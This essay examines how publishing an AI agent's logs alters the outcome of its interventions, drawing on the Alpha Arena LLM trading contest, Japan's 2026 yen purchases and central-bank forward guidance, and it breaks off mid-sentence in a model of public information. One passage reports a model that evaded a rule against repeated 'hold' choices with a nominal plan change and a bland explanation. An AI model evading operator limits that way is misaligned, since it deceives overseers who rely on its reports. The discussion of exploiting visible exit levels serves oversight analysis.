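# When disclosing an AI agent's interventions changes whether they work

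## Interventions, logs and the people who respond to them

AI agents are software systems that act to achieve goals with little human direction. Some trade securities or repair code, and others try to change what people do by talking to them. The companies that run these agents, and their regulators, often want a record of every action. Publishing that record can change the results of those actions, because many of them depend on how people respond, and those people may read the record. Economists have studied versions of this problem since the 1920s, mostly for forecasts and public policy.

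Alpha Arena, a trading contest that the startup Nof1 opened in October 2025, is a small and well-documented example. Nof1 gave six large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives on Hyperliquid, an exchange where outsiders can check every trade. It showed the models' messages on its website while the contest ran. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reproduces one trade in full. On the morning of 19 October, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought contracts on 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000 per bitcoin, a position of roughly $67,000 funded mostly with borrowed money. The record includes the model's reasons (mainly strong upward momentum), its stated confidence of 0.72 and its exit plan. Claude planned to sell at $111,000 to take the profit or at $106,361 to limit the loss, and to give up the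 trade if a certain momentum indicator fell below 40. It held the position for nearly 16 hours, until the price crossed $111,000 and an automatic order closed it.

Someone who reads that record before the sale and trusts the model can buy bitcoin too. A more sceptical reader can sell just under $111,000, ahead of the order they know is waiting there. A very rich one could try to drive the price down to $106,361, where the model's instructions would make it sell and depress the price further. ForkLog's *CZ Foresees AI Trading Surge Following DeepSeek's Success* (2025) quotes an adviser at the trading firm Amber Group who pointed out the exit levels on 19 October and recommended setting exits in advance. Nobody had much reason to attack this position, which was small next to the roughly 25,459 bitcoin of open contracts that the record lists on the exchange. Traders would read the log more closely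 if the agent had a billion dollars.

Claude's purchase was an *intervention*, meaning an action that an agent takes to change an outcome that also depends on how other people or programs respond. The *log* is the record of what the agent did, when, and on what inputs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "log" more broadly, for any record that an AI system generates in use, including error codes. An *overseer* is a person or body with the duty and the power to check and correct the agent. Most readers of Nof1's website were not overseers.

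A *strategic response* is a change in someone's behaviour that they make because they know or expect the agent's action. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,505 accounts in which copies of one language model traded real money in a market of 12 tokens. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. Copies of one model with similar information can make the same purchase without any of them reading another's log, so these purchases may not have been strategic responses.

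An agent's *decision rule* maps what it observes to what it does. People can infer the rule from a long enough log even if nobody publishes it. Barton and colleagues studied a second group of agents, which traded at live prices with mostly simulated money and saw a panel listing the day's top three gainers, among other assets. The third-ranked gainer attracted about 1.75 times as many trades as the fourth-ranked, which the panel left out. Anyone who had learned this pattern could anticipate the group's next purchases, or try to push an asset into third place. Barton and colleagues used internal data much richer than a public log, so an outsider would need longer to find the same pattern.

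### Four choices inside the word "transparency"

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that asking what to disclose, to whom, and when is more useful than asking only whether to disclose, which is how debates about transparency often frame the question. They write mainly about software that makes decisions on loans or jobs, though they extend the argument to AI agents. For an agent's log, it also helps to ask how much detail to disclose.

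Disclosure can cover an agent's actions, its reasons or the rule it follows. Alpha Arena's public could see the actions, the stated reasons and the template of the prompt that fed market data to the models, but Nof1 withheld the system prompt, which held the standing instructions. A rule is more useful than a record of past actions because it lets people respond to the next action before it happens. Stated reasons are the least dependable of the three. Agents in the simulated-money group often worked out, before opening a position, how far the price could fall before the exchange closed it. Barton and colleagues found that the agents chose the same position sizes anyway, and that the exchange closed 5.8% of the positions with such a stated calculation, compared with 1.2% of those without.

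When to disclose an action depends on its *sensitive period*, the time during which others could use knowledge of the action to act against it. For Claude's bitcoin trade, this lasted just under 16 hours. After the sale, an attacker could no longer use the $106,361 exit level. *Delayed disclosure*, which means publishing a set time after the action, therefore protects a single trade. Japan's finance ministry has relied on it when buying yen unannounced. Delay protects the decision rule much less, because others can still learn how the agent behaves from old records.

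Disclosures vary in *detail*, from every order to a single total. *Aggregated disclosure* means publishing totals or summaries without the individual actions. If Nof1 had published only the six models' combined bitcoin holdings each week, readers would have learned whether the models were betting overall on a rise in its price, but not the price at which any of them planned to sell.

The last choice is who receives the information. Under *confidential disclosure*, overseers receive full records and the public does not. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish three audiences for a decision system: the people it judges, its operator's competitors, and the general public, on whose behalf someone should be checking it. These audiences overlap. Loan applicants are members of the public, so information published for accountability also reaches people who might use it to get a loan they should not get.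 Giving the information only to an oversight body is one way to allow accountability while preventing this misuse. But secrecy also prevents applicants from using the information to correct mistakes in their files or become better borrowers.

An operator can combine these choices freely, sending a regulator every order within the hour, for example, and publishing quarterly totals for everyone else.

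### A simple model of the response

The following arithmetic is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose an agent buys *q* units of some asset and other people, in response, buy a further *r* units (*r* is negative if they sell). If each unit moves the price by *k*, then

effect = *k*(*q* + *r*).

Let *k* be 0.01% per unit. If an agent buys 100 units and nobody responds, the price rises by 1.0%. If others respond to its log by buying 50 more units, the price rises by 1.5%. If they instead sell 80 units, the price rises by only 0.2%, and if they sell more than 100, it falls. Disclosure can therefore strengthen the intervention, weaken it or make no difference, and the formula does not determine which.

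People respond to what they can guess as well as to what they read. If they would have bought 20 units on rumour alone, the price would have risen by 1.2% without publication, and a log that brings their buying to 50 units adds 0.3 percentage points, not 0.5. Whether followers help also depends on the agent's aim. They help an authority that wants to raise a price, but they make the remaining purchases more expensive for a fund that is still halfway through its own buying.

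The sign of *r* has to be measured, and practitioners disagree about it even for a single exchange. Hyperliquid shows everyone each trader's positions, including the price at which the exchange would forcibly close them. After a trader known as James Wynn lost a $100 million position there in May 2025, some traders suspected that its visibility had helped others drive the price against it. DL News' *Why CZ says the time has come to hide trades* reports that Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the rival exchange Binance, then called for an exchange with hidden positions, arguing that people who can see a trader's weak point can "push the market to liquidate you". His argument implies a large negative *r*, but the evidence for it in the Wynn case is only suspicion. ForkLog reports that five months later, commenting on Alpha Arena, Zhao raised a different possibility, that if enough people used the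 same AI model, their combined buying could move prices. Some exchanges encourage customers to follow AI models in this way. BingX (2025) launched a contest in which customers could watch the models trade and copy them.

Jeff Yan, the founder of Hyperliquid's developer, defends publicly visible positions with an argument about *k*. According to Blockworks' *To take on Hyperliquid, Omni bets on privacy*, Yan holds that visibility lets market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) recognise orders that carry no hidden information and offer them better prices, so that even a very large order moves the market less. Edward Yu, a co-founder of a competing exchange that hides trades, answers that traders with a real advantage lose it once others can see their orders coming. Each founder sells the design he defends, though both may be right, because their arguments may apply to different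 traders. Hyperliquid's rapid growth, which Blockworks cites in favour of openness, suggests that many traders tolerate visibility, but it does not measure how anyone responds to a visible order.

### Announcements that defeat or fulfil themselves

Forecasts raised the same difficulty long before anyone logged what an AI agent did. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers who see the forecast take that road and fill it up, which makes the forecast *self-defeating*. A forecast can also be *self-fulfilling*, as when a video platform predicts that a viewer will like a clip and shows it prominently, making the viewer more likely to watch it. Both examples come from *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of how predictions influence the things they predict. The survey traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928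 that any economic forecast with authority and reach would change the economy and so undermine its own accuracy.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. Let *x* be the published forecast of some share between 0 and 1, and let *R*(*x*) be the share that results once people have read it. The forecast comes true if *R*(*x*) = *x*. At a forecast of 0 the result cannot be lower than the forecast, and at a forecast of 1 it cannot be higher. So if *R* has no jumps, the two must be equal for at least one forecast. Suppose the share of drivers who take a bridge is 0.8 − 0.6*x*. A forecast of 20% puts 68% of them on the bridge and a forecast of 80% puts 32% there, but a forecast of 50% comes true. If *R* does have a jump, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if every driver takes the bridge when the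 forecast is 50% or less, and none does otherwise, no forecast can come true.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved the more general result that a forecaster can always make predictions that are accurate by a statistical standard, however people respond to them. It also showed that these predictions are often undesirable. For example, a forecast of a shortage may set off hoarding that causes the shortage, so the forecast is accurate but people would have been better off without it.

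People may change their behaviour to match a prediction without noticing. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment with 201 participants in which an AI system's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over repeated rounds, although the system never updated how it made predictions. The participants had adapted to it, but their estimate of its accuracy stayed at about 57.6%.

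An agent that intervenes wants a particular outcome rather than an accurate forecast, but it can allow for the response in advance, as a forecaster does. Suppose others always respond in proportion to its purchase, so that *r* = *aq* and the effect is *kq*(1 + *a*). With the selling in the earlier example, *a* is −0.8, and an agent that wants a 1.0% rise must buy 500 units instead of the 100 it would need in secret. With the followers, *a* is 0.5 and about 67 units are enough. If *a* is −1 or lower, no purchase will raise the price. If the agent buys nothing and only announces something, *q* is zero and the whole effect is *kr*, so secrecy would remove the intervention altogether.

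### Why overseers need records

Nobody could supervise an agent that kept no log, even though keeping none would be the easiest way to stop publication from ruining its interventions. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, point out that an agent may take several consequential actions before any human notices the first. They also give the example of a hiring agent whose bias becomes apparent only across many decisions or companies. Barton and colleagues' trading agents had a similar fault. Across 6,400 closed positions, they typically borrowed as heavily in the most volatile markets as in the calmest, a pattern no one could have seen in a single trade.

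Records also help to assign responsibility. Of the 205 positions in that set that the exchange closed by force, 128 belonged to agents that combined a momentum strategy with the highest trading frequency, though these agents held only about 11% of all positions. Barton and colleagues concluded that the danger came more from choices made at setup than from the model's judgement on individual trades. An overseer who saw only the losses might well have blamed the model. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) recommends that operators record human approvals and overrides alongside the agent's own actions, so that an investigator can tell who decided what.

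The third use is correction. Nof1's engineers found that several models were mistaking the newest price data for the oldest, even when the prompt explained the order. The engineers reversed the order and the error stopped. In another test, they barred a model from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model submitted a nominal change of plan with a bland explanation, then went straight back to holding, while its internal reasoning contained complaints about the limit. A list of its actions and official explanations would not have shown the evasion, so an overseer sometimes needs the detailed, unflattering records that an operator would least like to publish.

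Activity logs for AI agents have already been proposed, including by Chan and colleagues and in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), but operators have reasons to keep such logs private. Cofone and Strandburg expect decision-makers to overstate the danger that people will exploit what they learn, because secrecy also hides bias and poor work. Commercial advantage is another reason for secrecy. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, predicts in ThinkAdvisor (2026) that once AI trading strategies start to work, the public will not hear about them for a while. If so, the logs available for study will come disproportionately from agents whose operators had little to lose by disclosing them. An operator who says that disclosure would ruin an intervention is making a claim about *r*. An overseer can check that claim only by comparing what happened when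 people knew of the agent's actions with what happened when they did not, which also requires a log.

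## Japan's unannounced yen purchases and their later publication

On 30 July 2026 Japan's government and central bank sold dollars to buy 7,975.6 billion yen (about $50 billion). It was their largest one-day yen purchase, and they did not announce it. They bought another 5,552.3 billion yen on 31 July, this time alongside the United States, and 1,871.4 billion on 3 August. The finance ministry published these daily figures on 9 November, according to Jiji Press' *(Update) Japan Bought Record 7.9 T. Yen in Forex Intervention July 30* (2026).

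Human officials made these decisions, so the episode is evidence about AI agents only by analogy. It is useful because Japan eventually publishes exactly how much yen it bought each day, which lets researchers check what traders guessed at the time.

### The purchases and the disclosures

Traders quote the exchange rate in yen per dollar, so a lower number means a stronger yen. Japan first tried to strengthen the yen in the spring. According to Adnkronos' *Japan Bought Record 6.27 T. Yen in April 30 Intervention*, the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said in late April that the time for "decisive action" was approaching, and the ministry's top currency official, Atsushi Mimura, gave people selling yen a "final advisory" to stop. Japan then bought yen without announcing it. The Ministry of Finance's *Foreign Exchange Intervention Operations* (2026) later reported purchases of 6,278.7 billion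 yen on 30 April, 780.2 billion on 4 May and 4,675.9 billion on 6 May. Buckland (2026) reported that the yen reached about 155 per dollar by 6 May and had fallen back to about 159.65 by 28 May. On 23 July it touched 163.99, its weakest level in almost 40 years.

The purchase of 30 July was during New York trading hours. The dollar briefly fell by about 5 yen, to below 158. By 31 July unnamed sources had confirmed the purchase to reporters, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Conducts Forex Intervention* (2026). Also on 31 July, Japan's Ministry of Finance published its regular monthly total, which was zero. The figure was correct because it covered 29 June to 29 July, ending one day before the record purchase.

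The Americans were less discreet. On 31 July, photographers at Camp David photographed a to-do list in front of the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that read "Buy Japanese Yen (JPY) $5-10 bil." Axios' *The message beneath the yen intervention* (2026) describes this as part of a series of hints that ended when both governments confirmed the joint action on 3 August. Katayama (2026), in *Statement by Ms. KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance, Japan*, confirmed the joint purchase of 31 July and promised not to hesitate to make another. Her statement gave no amounts and left out the much larger purchase of 30 July. The ministry bought yen again on the day she issued the statement and did not announce that purchase either.

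On 28 August Japan's Ministry of Finance published only the total of its yen purchases from 30 July to 26 August, which was 15,399.3 billion yen. It published the daily amounts in November. By then the yen had peaked at 152 to the dollar on 8 September and fallen back to about 158, according to Xinhua's *Japan's record single-day yen intervention revealed in official Q3 data* (2026).

Japan therefore uses both aggregated and delayed disclosure. The monthly total comes out about two days after the month-long window closes, and the daily figures come out about 40 days after the quarter ends. The wait for a daily figure is about 130 days for a purchase on 1 July, but only 40 for one on 30 September. Both of the 2026 campaigns began within the first three days of a new monthly window, so the wait for even the total was almost as long as the schedule allows. The timing may be a coincidence, since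 the spring purchases fell in a holiday period and the July ones came when the yen was near a 40-year low.

### What secrecy can do for a purchase

Economists usually distinguish three ways that buying a currency can raise its price. One is *order flow*, the pressure of the purchases themselves. A large buyer uses up the cheapest offers and pays more for the next ones, and dealers who notice the buying raise their prices. The buying can also trigger other traders' automatic orders. *Yen rises amid speculation of more intervention after U.S. support* (Glass, Cheng and Carson, 2026) quotes a strategist who expected the dollar to drop below 155 yen if it reached the levels at which traders had placed orders to cut their losses. Claude's exit price in the Alpha Arena contest was a weak point of the same kind, except that here the authority would be the one to profit.

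The *portfolio balance* channel works by changing what investors hold. When the ministry buys yen and sells dollars, private investors end up with fewer yen assets and more dollar assets. If they care about the mix, the yen must rise before they will accept the new one. Central banks often *sterilise* such purchases, replacing the money withdrawn from the banking system so that interest rates do not change, but the mix of assets still shifts. This channel works without publicity, but it is likely to be weak in a market as large as the yen's. The purchase of 30 July was roughly half a percent of daily turnover in the world's currency markets, which Glass and colleagues put at $9.5 trillion. Much of that turnover is dealers passing the same positions among themselves, so the comparison understates the purchase's relative size. Even so, the yen's jump of more than 3% within the day suggests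 that many other people traded in the same direction.

They may have done so because of *signalling*, which means influencing others through what they infer from an action or statement, apart from its direct effect. Traders can take a purchase as a sign that the authorities dislike the current price, will buy again or will raise interest rates. Traders must notice a signal to respond to it, so signalling needs some publicity, though a rumour may be enough. Officials can also signal without buying. Inkyo and Hidaka (2026), in *Bessent joins Japan to help reverse months of yen losses*, report that the New York Fed asked at least two large American banks to check the yen's price against the euro, a request that banks understand as a warning.

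Secrecy mainly keeps traders from exploiting the ministry's orders. If traders know that the ministry will buy 5 trillion yen tomorrow, they can buy yen today and sell it to the ministry at a higher price. This is *front-running*, or trading ahead of a known order to profit from the price change it will cause. The yen rises early, the ministry pays more, and the traders' selling then cancels part of the intervention's effect. Knowing when the ministry will stop is just as useful, since anyone who wants to sell yen can wait until then.

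A daily record would also reveal the days on which the ministry did nothing. After 3 August it bought no more yen for at least three weeks, but traders did not know this. On 7 August, The Straits Times' *Yen surrenders nearly half its gains from US-Japan intervention* (2026) reported speculation that the authorities might step in again. Traders betting against the yen that week had to allow for another purchase, a worry that a daily record would have removed.

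Authorities openly give reasons of this kind. South Korea's national pension fund invests so heavily abroad that its trades affect the won. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Macroeconomic and Foreign Exchange Policies of Major Trading Partners* (2026) reports that the governor of the Bank of Korea wanted the fund to adopt more "strategic ambiguity" so that its currency management would work better. The usual reasons for openness are that a public commitment is more credible, that citizens can judge how their reserves are spent, and that trading partners can check that a country is not holding its currency down to help its exporters. Japan pursued both sets of aims at once. It publicized its intentions, with warnings in April and a threat of further action in August, but kept the dates and amounts secret.

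### Do announced purchases work better?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Is Foreign Exchange Intervention Effective?* (2019), in which Fratzscher, Gloede and three co-authors studied daily data on interventions in 33 countries from 1995 to 2011, much of it never public before. They found success rates above 80% by some criteria, including smoothing a currency's movements. Shifting the level of a freely floating currency, as Japan wanted to do, was harder. It took large amounts, and it worked better when the authorities made the intervention public and backed it with statements. For Japan, Gnabo and Teiletche used option prices from 1992 to 2004 to estimate what traders expected of the yen, and found that open interventions, including purely verbal ones, moved those expectations more than secret purchases did.

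Both results favour publicity, but neither shows that a given secret purchase would have worked better if announced. Officials choose which purchases to announce, and they may well choose the ones they expect to succeed. Suppose, for example, that 100 interventions are supported by interest-rate policy and succeed 80% of the time, while 100 others lack that support and succeed 40% of the time, and that announcing makes no difference to either group. If officials announce 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, 72% of the announced interventions succeed, compared with 48% of the secret ones. A researcher who could not observe the policy support would wrongly attribute the difference of 24 percentage points to the announcements. Selection can also make announcing look less effective than it is, if officials go public only when secret buying has failed.

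The 2026 purchases would cause this problem in a dataset. The United States joined the purchase that Japan confirmed within days, so any extra effect might come from US involvement rather than from the publicity. The other purchases are also hard to classify. The ministry never announced the 30 July purchase, but newspapers reported it within a day, and many traders did not recognise the 3 August purchase for three months.

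Researchers can avoid the comparison by studying only secret purchases. Naef and Weber did this in *How Powerful Is Unannounced, Sterilized Foreign Exchange Intervention?*, using declassified Bank of England records. Unannounced purchases involve little signalling, so their measured effect is closer to the direct effect of the trades. With this design, researchers cannot measure what an announcement would have added.

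Past interventions also suggest that publicity alone does not produce a lasting effect. *USD/JPY intervention helped by negative NFP* (2026), a research note from the Japanese bank MUFG, reviews the joint interventions of 1995, 1998 and 2011, all of which governments confirmed in official statements. Each time, the exchange rate later went back past the level at which the authorities had intervened, and it turned for good only after interest rates or economic policy had changed. Xinhua similarly attributes the yen's return to 158 in the autumn of 2026 to the gap between American and Japanese interest rates. If that is right, the choice between secrecy and disclosure affected the yen for days or weeks, and the interest rate gap determined its level by November.

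### What traders worked out before November

Traders could estimate a large purchase before the ministry published the amount, because commercial banks pay for the ministry's yen purchases out of their deposits at the Bank of Japan. The Bank projects the change in those deposits, and private money brokers publish forecasts that exclude intervention. The difference is an estimate of the purchase. After the intervention of 30 April, Reuters (2026) reported a projected outflow of 9.48 trillion yen against forecasts of 4 to 4.5 trillion, which implied a purchase of up to 5.48 trillion. Swift (2026) applied the same method to the May purchases, and Jiji Press' *Japan Likely Bought 5 T. Yen in Forex Intervention Fri* (2026) applied it to the purchase of 31 July. The table compares such estimates with the amounts the ministry later published.

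| Date (2026) | Bought, trillion yen | Estimate at the time, trillion yen | Days until the daily figure appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 6.28 | up to 5.48 (Reuters) | 99 |
| 4 May | 0.78 | no separate estimate | 95 |
| 6 May | 4.68 | up to 5.01, perhaps with 4 May (Swift) | 93 |
| 30 July | 7.98 | 8.45 (Inkyo and Hidaka) | 102 |
| 31 July | 5.55 | 4.5 to 6 (Jiji Press) | 101 |
| 3 August | 1.87 | none (MUFG) | 98 |

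The delay in official publication hid little about the size of the large purchases, because traders could get estimates within about two days. The estimate for 30 April was 13% too low and the one for 30 July was 6% too high, close enough to tell whether the ministry had spent 2 trillion yen or 8 trillion.

On the morning of the 3 August purchase, the yen swung from a small loss to a gain of 1.4%, then lost much of the gain. Glass and colleagues quote a Macquarie strategist who correctly thought that the price movement "looks like intervention", but they also raise the possibility that nervous traders or algorithms had caused it. Xinhua's *Japanese yen rises sharply against U.S. dollar amid warnings of further intervention* (2026) linked the jump to the ministry's confirmation of the joint action, which may have contributed. MUFG found no sign of a purchase that Monday in the central bank's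 accounts and wrongly assumed that there had been only two days of buying.

Still, price jumps are not a good guide to the size of a purchase. The yen rose by more than 3% at its peak on 30 July, when Japan bought nearly 8 trillion yen. Anyone who applied the same ratio to the 1.4% rise on 3 August would have guessed a purchase of about 3.7 trillion, twice the true amount. On 31 July Japan bought 5.55 trillion and the Americans were buying too, but the yen gained only a little over 1% by the close. In the simple model given earlier, the price reflects *q* + *r*, the agent's purchase plus everyone else's response, and an outsider who sees only the price cannot separate the two.

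The undated total of 28 August, 15.4 trillion yen, was another clue to the intervention of 3 August. Subtracting the estimates for the first two days leaves between 0.95 and 2.45 trillion yen unexplained, a range that contains the true figure for the third. But the April estimate had been wrong by 0.8 trillion, so the gap could have been an estimation error. Reuters' *Japan spent record $96.5 billion to support yen over past month* (2026) named only the two July dates on 28 August. Ten days later, Jiji Press' *Japan Forex Reserves Fall by 79,575 M. Dlrs in Aug* (2026) attributed a record fall in Japan's reserves to interventions in late July. TMTPost's *日本夏季曾三次干预汇市以提振日元*, a Chinese news item of 9 November, reports that the third day surprised the market.

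The missing day also distorted judgements of whether the campaign had worked. On 7 August MUFG measured the yen's gain from 163.30, before the first purchase, to Friday's close of 157.28, and found that the currency had since lost about one yen of that six-yen gain. The Straits Times measured to Monday's peak of 155.23 instead and concluded that nearly half of the gain had gone. If the ministry was partly responsible for Monday's rise, less of the intervention's effect had lasted than MUFG thought. Outsiders could not determine whether it was until November.

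Old records also help people predict the next purchase. Glass and colleagues quote Goldman Sachs strategists who expected Japan to buy again if the yen weakened, because it had done so in May. They also mention an International Monetary Fund guideline under which a currency may count as freely floating if its government intervenes in no more than three episodes in six months, each lasting at most three business days. On 3 August, traders could use this guideline to guess that the ministry had one day left, and it did buy that day and then stop. The daily figures for the spring, published on 7 August, showed another campaign with three days of purchases. This does not prove that the ministry follows the guideline, and six purchases are very few to learn a decision rule from.

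An AI agent that trades thousands of times a quarter would reveal far more under the same disclosure schedule. A finance ministry can move prices by announcing that it might act, because traders know how large its reserves are. Most trading agents lack this influence, so they have less to gain from publicity, which further weakens the analogy.

### How overseers check

The US Treasury oversees other countries' currency policies to a limited extent. Under laws of 1988 and 2015, it reports to Congress on major trading partners and can name a country as a currency manipulator. In its July 2026 report, the Treasury called Japan "exceptionally transparent", citing its monthly intervention totals and quarterly publication of daily amounts. Japan had committed to monthly disclosure in a joint statement with the Treasury in September 2025. The praise was for the publication schedule, since Japan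 did not intervene in 2025, the year under review.

Other governments disclose their interventions more slowly or more privately. South Korea publishes its interventions quarterly, a quarter late, but has agreed to exchange the data with the Treasury every month. Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia publish nothing, but told the Treasury confidentially how much foreign currency they had bought. The public can't see those figures, so it has to trust that the Treasury used them properly.

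Taiwan's central bank promised in November 2025 to publish its intervention figures at least quarterly, with a quarter's lag. The Treasury found the bank's figures broadly consistent with its own estimates, so it was not relying on the bank's word alone. An overseer who saw only the annual total for 2025 would have missed most of the bank's intervention. In the first half of the year, the bank bought $13.25 billion of foreign currency, about 3.1% of economic output in those months, mostly while the Taiwan dollar was under strong pressure to rise in May. It later sold some of that currency, leaving net purchases for the year of $7.7 billion, or 0.8% of annual output.

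China does not disclose its interventions, so the Treasury cannot even tell whether it was supporting the yuan or holding it down. The Treasury uses two indirect measures. Changes in the central bank's foreign assets imply that China sold $105 billion of foreign currency in 2025, which would support the yuan. Data on currency settlement by banks, including the large state-owned ones, imply purchases of $323 billion, which would hold it down. The second figure may include ordinary commercial business, and the first may miss buying that state banks did for the government. China's intervention meets the Treasury's test for persistence only by the second measure. The Treasury did not call China a manipulator, but it warned that China's lack of transparency would not stop it from doing so later. This is much worse for an overseer than Japan's three-month delay, because no later publication will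 show which estimate was right.

On 31 July 2026, the US Treasury sold euros and bought yen in a joint operation with the Japanese ministry it had assessed in this report earlier that month (Setser, 2026, *Why the U.S. Intervened to Prop Up Japan's Yen*). When it reports on the second half of 2026, the Treasury will have to judge an intervention it took part in. Outsiders can check that judgement against Japan's daily figures, but these cover only the Japanese side of the trades.

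## Forward guidance, where the announcement is the intervention

Economists call a central bank's statements about its future policy *forward guidance*. Japan's finance ministry could buy yen in secret and still move the exchange rate, but a central bank that uses forward guidance to lower long-term interest rates has to do so publicly, because people must hear the plan before they can act on it.

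A central bank directly controls little more than the rate on overnight loans, and few households or companies borrow overnight. The rates on mortgages and corporate bonds depend on what lenders expect the overnight rate to be over the life of the loan. Leaving aside the extra interest that lenders charge for risk, a two-year rate is roughly the average of today's one-year rate and the one-year rate that people expect next year. If today's one-year rate is 0% and people expect it to be 2% next year, the two-year rate is about 1%. If the central bank convinces people that next year's rate will also be 0%, the two-year rate falls to 0% today, even though the bank has bought nothing and has not changed its own rate.

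The timing of disclosure therefore matters in the opposite way from a currency purchase. From 1983 to 1999 the committee that sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve voted at each meeting on the likely direction of its next moves. Campbell, Evans and colleagues point out in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (2012) that it published the result only after the following meeting, when the information was out of date. In May 1999 the committee began to include its view of future policy in the statement it issued straight after each meeting. Campbell and colleagues separated surprises about the current rate in such statements from surprises about its future path. News about the future path by itself moved the yields on government and corporate bonds, so the guidance affected the rates at which companies borrow.

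### Forecasts and promises

In January 2012 the Fed's committee said it expected to keep its rate exceptionally low until at least late 2014. Campbell and colleagues distinguish two ways to read such a statement. *Delphic* guidance, named after the Greek oracle, is a forecast that the economy will be so weak that the committee's usual policy will call for low rates. *Odyssean* guidance is named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. It is a promise to keep rates low even after a recovery would normally lead the committee to raise them.

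The two readings can push people in opposite directions. A company that takes "late 2014" as a promise expects cheap credit and a boom, and may invest more. If it takes the same words as a forecast, it learns that well-informed officials expect nearly three more bad years, and may invest less. Campbell and colleagues found signs of the second reading in data from 1994 to 2007. When the committee's statements unexpectedly pointed to higher rates, professional forecasters lowered their predictions of unemployment and raised their predictions of inflation. Higher rates by themselves should have the opposite effects, so the forecasters had apparently concluded that the committee knew of economic strength they had missed.

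A promise may also become harmful to keep. Suppose the committee promises during a slump to hold its rate at zero for three years. People borrow and spend more at once, as intended. Two years later the economy has recovered and prices are rising too fast. The promise has already produced the extra spending, so the best policy from then on is to break it and raise the rate. People who foresee this will discount the promise when they first hear it.

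Only its reputation holds the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee to its forward guidance. Bassetto (2019), in *Forward Guidance*, notes that the committee kept meeting eight times a year while its guidance was in force, and could have raised rates at any meeting by a simple vote. He models guidance as *cheap talk*, meaning messages that can be sent freely and do not limit what the sender can do later. In his model, an announcement adds nothing if the public already knows everything the central bank knows. It becomes useful when the bank has private information about its own aims or beliefs, and the public believes the announcement because the bank would lose credibility by deceiving them.

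Stating when a promise ends can make it less painful. Charles Evans of the Chicago Fed, one of Campbell's co-authors, proposed in 2011 that the committee pledge to keep its rate at zero until unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. The second condition limits the damage if prices rise quickly. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) estimates that the Fed's actual guidance did worse than a fixed policy rule would have done in the first years after the 2008 financial crisis. From late 2011, after the committee had begun to name dates, its promises appear to have raised economic activity and brought inflation closer to target. Both findings depend on the model the researchers used to simulate the alternative policy, since nobody observed the economy under it.

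### The bond purchases that the European Central Bank never made

The European Central Bank (ECB) provided a more dramatic case in 2012. Investors had come to doubt that several governments would repay their debts in euros. *Quantifying the Impact of ECB Policies during the Debt Crisis*, a summary from the American economic research organisation NBER, reports that yields on Irish, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish government bonds rose from around 2% in 2009 to between 7% and 20% in 2011. Greek two-year bonds yielded 200% in 2012. Such fears can be self-fulfilling, because investors who expect a default demand more interest, which makes default more likely.

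On 2 August 2012 the ECB announced it might buy the bonds of governments in trouble, and on 6 September it published the terms in *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012). It would buy mainly bonds with one to three years left to run, and only if the government had accepted a programme of economic conditions. The ECB set no limit in advance on how much it would buy. With a limit, investors could have worked out when the money would run out and sold before then. The ECB also said it would accept the same treatment as private creditors. Otherwise each purchase might have pushed the remaining private holders further back in the queue for repayment.

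Such an announcement can lower yields by itself. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that a government will default within a year and repay only half of what it borrowed. They must charge 12.5% interest to break even, since 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. If the announcement convinces them that the chance of default is only 2%, they break even at about 1%. The central bank has spent nothing, and the government's debt is now much easier to repay, which helps justify the investors' new belief.

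The ECB never bought any bonds under the programme, yet yields fell sharply. In *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases*, Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen (2017) studied it together with an earlier programme under which the bank did buy bonds. According to NBER, two-year yields fell by 4 percentage points in Italy and Spain, 5 in Ireland and Portugal, and 10 in Greece. Across Italy, Spain and Portugal, Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute 37% of the fall to a lower risk of default, 13% to a lower risk that a country would leave the euro and repay in a weaker currency, and the other half to reduced *market segmentation*, in which too few investors are willing to hold a particular bond. These figures combine the effects of actual purchases and the unused promise, so they do not measure the effect of the announcement alone.

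The ECB had promised to publish its total holdings under the programme weekly and a breakdown by country monthly. An overseer could have learned a good deal from this aggregated disclosure if the bank had bought anything, but it bought nothing. The empty record could not show whether the ECB was ready to buy without limit or would have backed out at the first request, and the bank had kept "full discretion" to decide whether to start.

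### When people give an announcement too much weight

Guidance reaches everyone at once, so any mistake in it also reaches everyone. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) showed that a more accurate public announcement can leave people worse off, even if everyone is rational and the announcer is honest.

In their model, each person chooses a number, such as a price or an investment plan. The best choice for society is the true state of the economy, *θ*, which nobody knows exactly. Each person wants their number to be close to both *θ* and the numbers others choose, like an investor who plans to resell soon. The weight on matching others is *r*, between 0 and 1, and the weight on matching *θ* is 1 − *r*. (This *r* is unrelated to the response in the earlier model of prices.) Everyone sees the same announcement *y*, which equals *θ* plus a random error. Each person *i*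 also has a private clue *xᵢ*, which equals *θ* plus an error of their own. The announcement has *precision* *α* and each private clue has precision *β*, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error.

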